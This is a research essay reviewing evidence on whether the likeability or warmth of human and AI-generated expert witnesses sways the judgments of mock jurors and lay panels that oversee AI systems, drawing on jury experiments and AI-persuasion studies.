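# How Simulated Expert Testimony Sways Lay Bodies That Oversee AI

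## What is a simulated expert, and when does its manner distort a judgment?

A lay oversight body, such as a citizens' jury, citizens' assembly or oversight board, is a group of non-specialists who judge an AI system or AI policy on behalf of a wider public. Few members can read a technical evaluation of an AI model unaided, and until recently they needed a human expert to explain it. Software can now generate a speaker with a face, a voice and a pleasant manner to present the same material. It is an open question whether the speaker's manner changes what the group concludes when the claims and evidence stay the same. Psychologists have studied this question with human experts for decades, mostly using mock juries.

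### The lay bodies, and one that met in Brussels

Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries differ mainly in size and length. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD study, Česnulaitytė found that assemblies averaged 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings (from only six cases), while juries and panels averaged 34 people and 4.1 days. Organizers of both choose members by lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population. Members learn about the subject, deliberate, and then write recommendations. Usage of the names varies. DemNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats "jury", "panel" and "council" as local words for an assembly, while the British participation charity Involve would reserve "assembly" for processes with at least 40 members and 30 hours of meetings.

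An oversight board is a standing body that handles a stream of cases. Its members may know a great deal about law or public service and still be lay people when it comes to machine learning. Perhaps the closest well-documented parallel is the Toronto Planning Review Panel, which Česnulaitytė describes. Its 28 members were residents chosen by lot, who trained for four days and then met for 11 full days between 2015 and 2017 to advise the city's planners.

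One example of lay people reviewing an AI system is a citizen jury that researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel ran in May and June 2024. The jury considered how AI should decide the distribution of energy, a question posed in *Shape the Future* (2024), the call for participants from FARI, a Brussels AI institute. In the scenario, the grid could not supply every home, and a hypothetical AI system would choose which households got electricity and how much. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports that the organizers picked 20 residents from about 100 volunteers. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third. Each session lasted eight hours, and jurors spent about a third of the process learning. They finished with seven guiding principles, one of which was that the system must not cut off a supply before someone has validated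 the situation.

Two expert witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, did much of the explaining, and the jurors also took home a folder of reading. An outside organization recruited the witnesses and ran the sessions for the sake of neutrality. That neutrality was limited, because early in the planning the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. One juror complained afterwards of "no debate about if AI is necessary". Jurors also kept asking how the system would work and what data it would use, but nobody could give them a definite answer.

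*Ana Pop Stefanija*, Rogliano and Pop Stefanija's interview with the organizer, puts the total work at around nine months, including finding and guiding the expert witnesses. Demand for such explanation continues. In *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, Hannaert (2026) announced an assembly of about 65 residents on responsible digital technology for autumn 2026, with staff of the same AI institute among the experts. An organizer might understandably want a simulated expert that costs little and is always available.

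### How a persona takes the expert's place

Courts invite an expert witness when a decision depends on knowledge that jurors do not usually have. The expert shares that knowledge and may also offer an opinion, so the testimony often works as a persuasive message whether or not the expert intends it to (Valez, Neal and Kovera, 2016, *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion*). Witnesses in citizens' assemblies are meant to have a milder role. Under Involve's standards, *Generative learning*, they should support the members' discussion without leading it, and members should write their own questions and have time to ask them. Experts explain and answer questions in both settings, but citizens' juries usually lack the opposing lawyer who, in court, has a reason to attack the answers.

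A simulated expert is an AI-generated persona, in text, voice or video, that presents specialist information as an expert witness would. The medium determines how much of the testimony anyone can check beforehand.

With scripted video, every member sees the same performance, and an advisory group can review the script line by line. A live voice agent can answer follow-up questions, so no one has vetted all of its answers. Text chat removes the face and voice but keeps tone, length and wording, and each member may have a different private conversation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses an AI "expert on tap" for deliberating groups, which could draw either on a vetted, balanced set of documents or on a web search. Chat is closer to a script when it uses the vetted documents than when it searches the web.

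These personas are good enough to take seriously. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) tested WitnessSim, which generates a witness's answers at a deposition, the sworn questioning before a trial. Two practicing attorneys each preferred the generated testimony at least as often as the real testimony. A third evaluator, who had helped develop the system, picked out the real testimony 90% of the time. Three evaluators provide only weak evidence, but a lay panel is surely more like the attorneys than the developer. Outside the laboratory, MIT students have already held an assembly with AI personas, and an Arizona court has watched an AI-generated video of a dead man.

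### Who chooses the manner

Human experts can change their manner only so far. Valez and colleagues advise them to be respectful and pleasant, hold eye contact, and speak at a moderate pace with moderate certainty, but a real witness will manage only some of this. A persona's manner can be set directly. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 2025) used a single written prompt to fix both the side that a GPT-5 chat assistant took on an issue and how extroverted it sounded.

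The sponsor of a simulated expert is whoever commissions, scripts or configures it. The problem is most serious when the sponsor is the developer under review, because that company chooses both the evidence and the delivery, and can try many deliveries on test audiences before the panel sees one. Even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone, keeping the version that audiences like best optimizes the expert's manner for approval, and this helps the company most when its evidence is weak.

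In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang argue that human evaluators' verdict cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government, if AI labs hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. A persona is in an even weaker position because it has no professional reputation to lose by shading an answer.

Giving the job to a neutral sponsor would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. The Brussels researchers had no product to sell, but their project still narrowed what the jury could discuss. A neutral sponsor's persona might also sway people by its manner, but an interested sponsor's would sway them in the sponsor's favor.

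### Separating style from substance

To help define what counts as an error, let J(c, s) be the judgment a panel reaches when it receives content c in style s. Content covers the claims and the data and methods behind them. Style covers the presentation traits, which are the features of delivery that a sponsor can change without changing the content. J can be a score out of 100 or the share of members who vote yes.

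The style effect, J(c, s1) − J(c, s2), is the difference in judgment when the same content is presented in two manners. The quality effect, J(c1, s) − J(c2, s), is the difference when the manner stays the same but c1 has stronger evidence than c2. A panel with good sensitivity trusts strong evidence more than weak evidence, so it shows a large quality effect.

In an invented example, a developer wants Brussels to adopt its brownout system, and panels score its readiness from 0 to 100. In the strong version of the safety evaluation, an independent laboratory ran 10,000 simulated brownouts, included homes with medical equipment and reported every failure. In the weak version, the developer ran 200 cases of its own choosing and left those homes out. Some panels hear a friendly persona read the evaluation, and others hear a curt persona read the same findings in the same order.

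| | Friendly persona | Curt persona | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evaluation | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Weak evaluation | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Quality effect | 12 | 20 | |

The quality effect averages 16 points and the style effect 12, but reporting only these averages would obscure how style can change a decision. If the city requires a score of 65, the strong evaluation passes with either persona, while the weak one passes only when the friendly persona presents it. Friendliness also cuts the quality effect from 20 points to 12, so the panels that heard the friendly persona were worse at telling a sound test from a poor one. A real panel would see only one cell of this table, chosen by the sponsor, and could not work out from its own reaction how much of the score was due to manner.

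A style effect distorts a judgment only when the trait carries no information about evidence quality, meaning how well valid methods, relevant competence and data support the opinion. A human expert who hesitates before an answer may be unsure of it, so it is sensible for a listener to give that answer less weight. A synthetic voice breaks this link between hesitation and doubt. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) built a warm voice for a medical adviser and added audible breaths and a German "ähm" only to make it sound human.

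Plain language is a harder case because it changes both the delivery and how much of the content the panel understands. A reasonable test is whether simpler wording increases the quality effect, meaning that it helps the panel separate strong evaluations from weak ones. If it does, the wording is useful to the panel, even if it also changes the scores.

### Liking, agreeing and deciding

J is also ambiguous, because studies measure at least three different things and often switch between them. They may measure how credible or likeable a listener finds the speaker, whether the listener comes to agree with the speaker's opinion, or what the listener decides, which is what a city council acts on. A persuasiveness rating, the score a listener gives for how credible or weighty the testimony is, belongs with the first of these.

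Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, choose a diagnosis, hear an AI recommendation, and choose again. The AI used the same wording in either a warm voice or a flat, machine-like one. Participants rated the warm voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, though no more competent, but the voice made no detectable difference to how often they changed their diagnosis. They changed it in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed.

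That is encouraging up to a point. The result for confidence is fairly precise, as the voices' effects differed by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of about 0.3 either way. For changes of diagnosis, the margin is so wide that it does not rule out a real voice effect. Listeners also found both voices rather artificial. More important for an oversight body, the AI's advice varied in whether it agreed with the listener. No one scored the advice as right or wrong, so the 45.7% measures readiness to follow an AI and does not measure sensitivity to good evidence.

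An AI's effect on people's opinions can also be a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked with 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second study, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Yet the versions of the AI that most improved people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one study and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few conditions, the studies could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and signing a petition is unlike voting on a safety case after days of discussion. Still, these data do not support inferring that participants would have decided differently because they found the expert more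 persuasive.

Eder and colleagues found that people judged an AI assistant more competent, warm and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. Panel members may therefore rate a persona highly mostly because it said what they already thought, which is another weakness of these ratings.

### Why technical evidence might make manner matter more

The usual theory here is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People take the central route to persuasion when they weigh the arguments, which requires both motivation and the ability to follow them. When they lack either, they take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is, how long the message is or how other people react.

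Valez and colleagues describe a 2000 experiment by Cooper and Neuhaus in which mock jurors heard a civil case about whether industrial chemicals had caused a man's cancer. In one version, the expert said that the chemicals caused liver disease in animals. In another, the expert gave much the same findings in terms like "hepatomegalocytosis". The experimenters also varied the expert's fee. Jurors who heard plain language ignored the fee, whereas those who heard jargon found the lower-paid expert more persuasive. A large fee may be evidence of an expert's motives, so it is not purely a matter of presentation, like a smile. But the experiment does show that the same cue influenced jurors only when the content was hard to follow.

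Under the model, as technical evidence about AI gets harder, the effect of style should grow and the effect of quality should shrink. An evaluation full of benchmark scores and error rates should be close to the worst case. But the model's two conditions for weighing evidence carefully are motivation and ability, and the Brussels jury probably met the first, since its members gave up three Saturdays and kept asking what data a system would use. They lacked answers, and most would have lacked the training to check them. A persona's manner should therefore matter most early in the learning phase and less as members learn the subject, if they do learn it.

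Some evidence counts against the view that listeners rely on surface cues. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues about conspiracy beliefs, asked participants whose belief had weakened what had persuaded them. The 584 people with usable answers overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. However, people are poor at identifying what persuaded them, as Valez and colleagues warn about interviews with real jurors, and it is more flattering to credit good arguments. The same warning applies to the malpractice jurors in their review who said that a doctor's demeanor had swayed them. Only an experiment that varies c and s separately can settle the question.

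### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a simulated expert before a lay body reviewing an AI system and varied the expert's manner independently of the evidence, though several studies come close.

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, use the right design for testing whether style and content interact. They showed 140 older adults a home voice assistant that explained its reminders and emergency alerts, and independently varied its personality and whether it cited earlier conversations or sensors in the home. Participants favored the agreeable assistant whichever source it cited, but sensor evidence gained more favor when the assistant was less extroverted, so style and content did interact. However, the study measured perceptions of the assistant, and it compared two kinds of source rather than a sound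 source with a flawed one.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that giving a panel of three AI advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions, compared with plain AI advisers. Only 27 to 31 people did each task with the human-like panel, too few to rule out a modest effect, and each person decided alone.

The courtroom studies have a relevant setting, but neither tested a simulated expert. *Hypothetical Courtroom* asked mock jurors about a human expert who had used AI. In *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases* (2025), 703 people watched an eyewitness describe an armed burglary, either on film or as a computer-generated figure with the same recorded voice. After adjusting for how attractive the witness looked, the study found higher ratings for the avatars. But the avatars were plainly artificial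 and dated from 2018 or earlier, and an eyewitness reports what she saw rather than asking people to trust a method they cannot check.

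## Do jurors believe a likeable expert more?

Jurors rate a likeable expert as more believable than a disagreeable one, sometimes by a wide margin, but researchers have not yet shown that likeability changes the sentence a juror chooses. The main experiments all used versions of one case, in which mock jurors must choose between death and life in prison for a man convicted of murder. A psychologist who interviewed him testifies that he will probably be violent again. Each participant watches or reads the testimony alone, rates the psychologist and gives a view on the sentence. Because the testimony is an argument for death, leaning towards death counts as following the expert.

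### Measuring credibility with adjectives

Most of these researchers measured believability with the Witness Credibility Scale, which Brodsky, Griffin and Cramer published in 2010. A listener rates the expert from 1 to 10 on each of 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "unkind" and "kind". Five pairs measure each of four qualities: knowledge, trustworthiness, confidence and likeability. Scores range from 5 to 50 for each quality and from 20 to 200 in total.

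On the likeability pairs, listeners rate how friendly, kind, respectful, well-mannered and pleasant the expert seems. These ratings count toward the total, so a friendlier expert scores as more "credible" even with a listener who believes her no more than before. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) puts likeability's share at about 7% of the variation in credibility, against about 70% for all four qualities together. Despite that small share, likeability can still affect the total in an experiment, because making an expert deliberately rude can change her likeability ratings a lot.

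### The early experiments

In 2009 Brodsky and colleagues trained two actors to play an expert psychologist in a likeable and a less likeable way, and showed each of 210 students one of the videos. The likeable expert smiled, kept eye contact, said "we" when talking about scientists or people in general, avoided jargon and made modest claims, such as saying he was "relatively certain". The less likeable one did not smile, let his gaze wander, used technical language and sounded too sure of himself. Both versions had the same credentials.

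The researchers left the likeability items out of the total to avoid the overlap, so the maximum was 150. The likeable expert averaged 120 and the other 112. Nearly all of this gap came from trustworthiness, where the scores were 37.6 and 29.8 out of 50. Ratings of knowledge and confidence hardly differed, and the students in both groups were about equally willing to impose a death sentence. Women's ratings accounted for the difference in credibility, but the sample had only 59 men, so this result is tentative.

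Neal and colleagues (2012) varied the expert's likeability, knowledge and gender independently. They recruited 290 students and dropped 25 who opposed the death penalty absolutely. The knowledgeable expert had a Yale education, board certification, 14 years of relevant experience and several interviews with the defendant. The less knowledgeable expert had worked for two years as a psychotherapist, had never assessed anyone's risk of violence and had met the defendant once, briefly. Likeable experts averaged 7.93 out of 10 per credibility item and dislikeable ones 6.49, a gap of 1.44. The gap between more and less knowledgeable experts was 0.59.

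On the face of it, manner counted for more than twice as much as competence. But part of the gap is probably circular, since Neal and colleagues report a total score and do not mention leaving out the likeability items. When Younan and Martire later used videos from the same experiment, likeability scores differed by 17.5 points between the two manners, or 3.5 points per item. Likeability items make up a quarter of the scale, so a difference of that size would by itself move the average by almost 0.9. That leaves about half a point for everything else. (The gap for knowledge has the same problem, on a smaller scale.)

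The students also estimated how likely the man was to be violent again, from 1% to 100%. The psychologist had just testified on this question, so the estimates measured how much the students agreed with the testimony. Neither the expert's likeability nor knowledge significantly changed these estimates or the students' sentencing ratings. The expert's gender mattered when the expert was dislikeable or less knowledgeable. Students rated the dislikeable woman less credible than the dislikeable man (6.25 against 6.69) and agreed with her less, with average estimates of 66% and 73%. They also rated the less knowledgeable woman less credible than the comparable man (6.71 against 7.06) and agreed with her less (68% against 74%). However, only one woman and one man played the expert, so these differences may be due to something about those two people other than gender.

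Parrott, Neal and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, varied the expert's knowledge without deliberately varying likeability. Their 136 students rated the more knowledgeable expert only slightly higher for knowledge, at 39.8 out of 50 compared with 36.0. Knowledge had no significant effect on trustworthiness ratings, agreement or sentencing. Unexpectedly, the students liked the less knowledgeable expert more, by 39.6 to 35.6.

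This may reflect the wording of the script rather than resentment of expertise. The knowledgeable expert said that, as far as he or she knew, "I've never been wrong", and Parrott and colleagues acknowledge that the line may have sounded arrogant. The result is also statistically fragile, because its p-value of 0.020 is above the corrected threshold of 0.01 that they set for these comparisons. The more important finding here is that the students were poor at telling a specialist from a near-novice. The researchers suspect that jurors assume anyone a court accepts as an expert knows enough.

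### Giving jurors something to judge

Perhaps the students had too little information. A juror who knows only an expert's degree and years of experience might reasonably rely on whether the person seems decent. Younan and Martire tested this by adding three pages of questioning to the same case. The new pages covered eight aspects of an expert opinion: the scientific validity of the discipline, general training, specialist training, personal track record, clarity about limits, supporting evidence, agreement with other experts, and impartiality.

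In the strong version, the psychologist had interviewed the defendant for 15 hours, used a validated risk assessment, had a measured accuracy of 90–94% and had testified equally often for each side. Independent specialists had checked the conclusion. In the weak version, a psychotherapist had talked to the defendant for 30 minutes and altered the assessment tool. Nobody had tested this expert's accuracy, and a law enforcement official working on the case had confirmed the opinion.

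The 218 American adults in Study 1 only read transcripts, so the expert's likeability depended entirely on wording. The likeable expert said "of course" when asked to repeat something and praised other people's work. The dislikeable one boasted, contradicted the lawyer aggressively and complained that questions were repetitive. The persuasiveness rating was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100, for the expert's credibility, the value of the testimony and the weight participants gave it.

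Study 2 had 238 participants, who were online workers and Australian undergraduates. It replaced the first part of the transcript with the earlier videos and kept the three extra pages as text. It also added a neutral condition, in which people read a transcript without the friendly or unfriendly touches.

| Mean persuasiveness | Likeable | Neutral | Dislikeable | Style effect (likeable minus dislikeable) |
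|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, strong evidence | 84.5 | – | 72.8 | 11.7 |
| Study 1, weak evidence | 62.7 | – | 47.9 | 14.8 |
| Study 1, quality effect | 21.8 | – | 24.9 | |
| Study 2, strong evidence | 80.6 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 11.5 |
| Study 2, weak evidence | 66.9 | 62.8 | 53.2 | 13.7 |
| Study 2, quality effect | 13.7 | 20.7 | 15.9 | |

With better information, people did tell strong evidence from weak, but the expert's style still affected their ratings. In Study 1 the quality effect was 22 to 25 points and the style effect was 12 to 15, so style moved the ratings a bit more than half as much as the evidence did. Wording alone, without a face or voice, produced the style effect, so the result is also relevant to simulated experts that communicate by text chat.

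In the invented Brussels example, friendliness made panels worse at telling a sound test from a poor one. Younan and Martire found no significant sign of this, as the expert's manner shifted ratings of strong and weak evidence by similar amounts. The gap between those ratings was smallest with the likeable expert in both studies, but the differences are well within what chance could produce. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the margin of error on the change in that gap in Study 1 is about 13 points either way. A study of this size could easily miss a change of eight points, the size of the one in the invented example.

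### A penalty without a matching bonus

In Study 2, the dislikeable expert scored about 12 points below the neutral one, while the likeable expert's score differed from the neutral one's by only 0.3 points. Younan and Martire conclude that being disliked hurts an expert but being liked does little to help. They say experts can take comfort that a friendly style does not strengthen weak evidence.

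I would be cautious about the second half of that conclusion.

The smiling video did not make the expert noticeably more likeable. The expert scored 40 out of 50 for likeability in the video, 38 in the neutral transcript and 22.5 in the unpleasant version. People seem to assume that an expert is pleasant until they see otherwise, which leaves little room for improvement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a speaker were much more likeable than people expect.

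The comparison also mixes the expert's manner with the medium, because the neutral testimony was text and the other two versions began with video. If watching a video made people slightly more critical, that could have hidden a benefit from friendliness. When the evidence was weak, which is the case that matters most, the likeable expert scored 4.1 points higher than the neutral one. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the data fit anything from a small loss to a substantial gain.

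A simulated expert may not start with the goodwill that jurors gave the expert in the neutral transcript. If panel members expect a machine to be cold, a warm manner could help more. None of these experiments can settle that, because every expert in them was presented as human.

### Why the sentences did not follow the ratings

Younan and Martire report that neither likeability nor evidence quality significantly affected the choice between death and life in prison. In Study 1, 29% of people chose death after reading the likeable expert and 35% after reading the dislikeable one, the opposite of what we would expect if likeability made the expert more persuasive. In Study 2, the figures were 28% and 24%. Across the two studies combined, the share choosing death was about 2.5 points higher with the dislikeable expert, plus or minus roughly nine points.

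Small samples are part of the explanation. Reliably detecting a rise from 25% to 35% would take about 330 people per group, but the two studies together had about 190 for each manner. They would probably have missed a real effect of five points, which can be enough to decide a close vote.

But low power is only part of the explanation. People who found the expert more persuasive were more likely to choose a death sentence, and in Study 1 each extra point of persuasiveness went with a 6% increase in the odds. If rating points gained through likeability had the same effect as any others, the likeable expert should have increased death sentences by more than ten percentage points. The upper end of Study 1's margin of error is an increase of only about five or six. Some of the link between ratings and sentences must therefore have another source. An obvious possibility is that people who already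 favored execution were more impressed by an expert who argued for it.

The result for evidence quality is less clear than the published test suggests. In Study 1, 44 of the 112 people who read strong evidence chose death (39%), compared with 26 of the 106 who read weak evidence (25%). A simple comparison of these groups gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would normally count as significant. The published regression includes an interaction term, so its figure for quality compares strong and weak evidence only among people who read the likeable expert, a much smaller group. But Study 2 found almost no difference, with 27% choosing death after strong evidence and 26% after weak. Evidence quality may have had a small effect on the sentence or none.

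The sentence may also depend mostly on things the expert doesn't control. In the 2009 experiment, general support for the death penalty was the only factor that clearly predicted sentencing by itself. The participants in Study 1 were almost evenly split on the death penalty, and they included people who would never impose it, whom no expert could have persuaded. *An Overview of Significant Findings from the Capital Jury Project* (2021), a summary of research on real death-penalty jurors, reports that almost half believed they knew the right punishment before the sentencing phase began, which is when the psychologist in these experiments testifies.

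Cain and Smith (2025), in *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, found something similar when they asked 425 American adults whether a man with schizophrenia who had shot someone was not guilty by reason of insanity. The expert's credentials barely affected total credibility, which was 149 out of 200 for a newly qualified psychologist with a master's degree and 152 for a board-certified one with a doctorate and over 20 years of experience. Participants' existing attitudes to the insanity defense predicted their answers much better. But the testimony lasted only about 45 seconds, so the expert had little chance to change anyone's mind.

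Other mock trials do link ratings of the expert to verdicts. *Perceptions of bias and credibility of male and female clinical psychologist and psychiatrist witnesses* (Kipoulas, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) showed 182 adults in England and Wales an expert who testified that a defendant's learning disability and ADHD affected his ability to appreciate the danger of starting a fire. Participants who found the expert more credible were more inclined to acquit. When the researchers tested the four parts of the Witness Credibility Scale together, only knowledge remained a significant predictor. In *The Message or the Messenger*, each extra point of satisfaction with an expert's explanation was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty vote, which was the verdict the testimony supported. The expert's level of education had no significant effect.

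These results suggest that experts who seem to know and explain their subject sway people more than experts who seem nice. But they are correlations, since nobody assigned jurors at random to be satisfied or to see the expert as knowledgeable. A juror who already wants to acquit has a reason to think well of a witness who recommends it. Likeability could also matter even if it drops out of such an analysis. In the 2009 experiment, a pleasant manner made experts seem more trustworthy, and in Study 1, trustworthiness was one of two ratings that predicted the sentence. An analysis that holds trustworthiness constant leaves out any effect likeability has through it. The random comparison of likeable and dislikeable experts includes that effect, so the lack of a difference there is better evidence that likeability is harmless.

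The best evidence that likeability doesn't sway jurors comes from Neal and colleagues' question about whether the defendant would be violent again. This is a factual matter on which the expert had just given an opinion, and jurors' views about execution should affect it less than they affect the sentence. The expert's likeability still made no significant difference, and given how much the answers varied, the study would probably have detected a shift of about six points. But the expert's knowledge made no significant difference either, so jurors may have been paying little attention to the expert when they formed their own view, rather than judging the expert on competence instead of charm.

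### When humility is also evidence

The older experiments, from 2009 and 2012, varied what the expert said as well as the expert's manner, so their results cannot be attributed to manner alone. The likeable expert admitted that psychologists do not know everything, while the dislikeable one overstated the certainty of the conclusions. Younan and Martire point out that acknowledging uncertainty and possible error is generally a mark of better expert evidence, so jurors who trusted the humbler expert more may have had a good reason. In 2009 the dislikeable expert also used jargon, which could have made the testimony harder to understand as well as less pleasant.

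The studies' design only partly separates the expert's style from his admissions of uncertainty. In the added pages, the expert with strong evidence admits that risk assessments are not perfectly accurate whether he is pleasant or not, and the expert with weak evidence never admits any limits. But the earlier testimony, with its modest and conceited versions, still comes before these pages. If admitted uncertainty explained most of the style effect, the effect should be much smaller for strong evidence, where both versions of the expert eventually concede some doubt. It was smaller in both studies, but only by two or three points. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something else, such as rudeness.

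A human witness who rudely dismisses reasonable questions may also dismiss evidence against their opinion, so giving that witness less weight isn't obviously a mistake. When a simulated expert's modesty or hesitation is scripted, it gives no clue to how the expert handles contrary evidence. A panel would do better to ask which errors the expert has named, and how large they are, than to notice that it sounds humble.

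### From a murder case to an AI review

Unlike members of a lay oversight body, participants in these experiments each heard one expert, decided without talking to anyone, and, in Younan and Martire's studies, spent well under an hour on the task. The four likeability and knowledge experiments also share a script and several researchers, so they are not fully independent. A flaw in the murder case, or something peculiar to death sentences, would affect all four.

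How well these findings apply to a panel probably depends on what the panel is asked to do. If a city asks its members to score a safety evaluation or say how much weight it deserves, the task closely resembles a persuasiveness rating, on which an expert with an unpleasant manner scored 12 to 15 points lower. If the city asks for a vote on whether to deploy the system, the sentencing results are the closer comparison. Those results are more reassuring, but they may be too reassuring, because many people hold firm views on execution before they enter a courtroom, whereas few residents of Brussels have a settled opinion on software that allocates electricity during a shortage. An expert can gain or lose more influence when people's prior attitudes are weaker.

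The penalty for being disliked could matter even if extra charm has no effect. A developer can make sure its simulated expert never sounds impatient, however often members repeat a question, while an independent human critic may be tired, defensive or bad with people. In Study 2, the likeable expert with weak evidence scored 66.9 and the dislikeable expert with strong evidence scored 69.1, so an abrasive manner offset almost all of the advantage of stronger evidence. Participants in that study never compared two experts directly. A direct comparison might make the differences in both evidence and manner more obvious.

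## Does a warm AI adviser persuade people more?

There is little experimental evidence so far that a warmer manner makes people follow an AI adviser more often. Warmth, meaning how well-intentioned and caring a speaker seems, could still mislead a panel in two ways. Panel members may give the same claims more credit when the speaker seems warmer, and making a model friendlier can also make its answers less accurate.

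Mock-jury researchers could mostly ignore the second problem because they wrote the witness's script. The style effect J(c, s1) − J(c, s2) assumes that the content c stays the same when the style changes. But a live AI persona composes its own answers, so its content may depend on its style. If c(s) is the content the model produces in style s, the actual difference for a panel is J(c(s1), s1) − J(c(s2), s2), which combines the effects of style and content.

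### An AI that argued against the experts

Of the experiments on listeners, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) comes closest to a public decision. In it, 407 people in the UK learned about an invented city considering a sensor-controlled flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

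The researchers invented the case so that, unlike mock jurors considering an execution, nobody would arrive with an opinion about it.

The experiment used a 2 × 2 design that varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant. All four versions used the same pre-written arguments, and the researchers instructed the assistant not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. Each answer consisted of a one-sentence reply, three bullet points and a closing invitation to reconsider the budget. The warm versions also opened with a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

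| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

Averaged over tailored and untailored explanations, warmth made almost no difference to how much the assistant persuaded people (1.9 points less persuasion, give or take 4.6). The assistant that was neither warm nor tailored its explanations lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone made the fall 7 to 8 points smaller, give or take nearly 7. When the assistant also tailored its explanations, warmth made the fall about 4 points larger, which could easily be chance.

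The main finding is that warmth's effect depended on tailoring. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one, but they did not test this. The result comes from a single experiment, with a p-value of 0.017, and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Warmth had no visible effect on decisions. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57.0% of those with a warm assistant switched to rejecting it, compared with 57.1% of those with a neutral one. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, so warmth could still have an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

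People's decisions changed much more than their ratings of the experts. Across all four groups, approval of the budget fell from 71% to 33%, while average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60. Many people evidently rejected the experts' budget while still thinking fairly well of the experts, so measuring confidence alone would have missed most of the assistant's influence.

### How much was due to the AI?

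The experiment doesn't show how much of this change was due to the AI, because nobody received the same arguments from a human or in a static text, and no group was asked to reconsider without hearing new arguments. Participants read one side, then heard the other and were repeatedly invited to reconsider, so a leaflet might have had the same effect. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. That goes beyond their evidence, since the AI always spoke second and the experts never replied.

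The researchers wrote the case so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer. Switching was therefore not necessarily a mistake, and the results don't measure how sensitive people are to good evidence.

The comparison between warm and neutral assistants is sounder because the researchers assigned people to them at random, but they tested only a narrow kind of warmth. They cite earlier research which found that smiling emoticons make a writer seem less competent in formal settings, and a flood budget is a fairly formal subject. The praise may also have sounded hollow, because the researchers supplied a set of questions and the assistant often praised participants for questions they had not thought of themselves. A persona that listened patiently and took a member's worry seriously might have more influence than one that says "Great question" every time.

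The wording also varied more than the phrase "same arguments" suggests. The warm assistants' answers were easier to read, even in the bullet points. After adjustment for readability, the penalty for warmth alone was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. (Readability changed along with warmth, so this adjustment cannot cleanly separate the two.)

### Neutral assistants are already fairly warm

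Another possible reason warmth did not help is that the neutral assistants already seemed fairly warm. Participants rated their warmth 4.5 out of 7, above the midpoint, and rated the warm assistants 5.4.

The jury research had a similar problem with its neutral expert, but the AI had more room to improve. If both scales run from 0% to 100%, the neutral human expert was already at 73%, while the neutral AI was at 58% and the warm one at 74%. The scales use different items, so they are only roughly comparable. People noticed the AI's extra warmth, but it did not detectably increase the AI's influence. This supports the idea that extra friendliness adds little somewhat better than the jury study does.

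This result also counts against the idea that warmth would help a machine more than a person because people expect machines to be cold. In this rough comparison, people found the neutral AI less warm than the neutral human expert, but making the AI warmer did not help. The experiment had no curt or rude assistant, so it cannot show whether a dislikeable AI would suffer the same penalty as dislikeable human experts.

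### An experiment in which warmth increased agreement

An earlier experiment by the same team points the other way. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis, and end with a cheerful offer of further help.

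People with the warm version of the chatbot had about twice the odds of choosing its answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030) and 1.9 times the odds when it was right (p = 0.057). For all the questions together, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The paper treats the first result as evidence that warmth makes people rely too much on wrong answers. Since the two estimates are so close, warmth probably increased agreement in general, if it had any effect.

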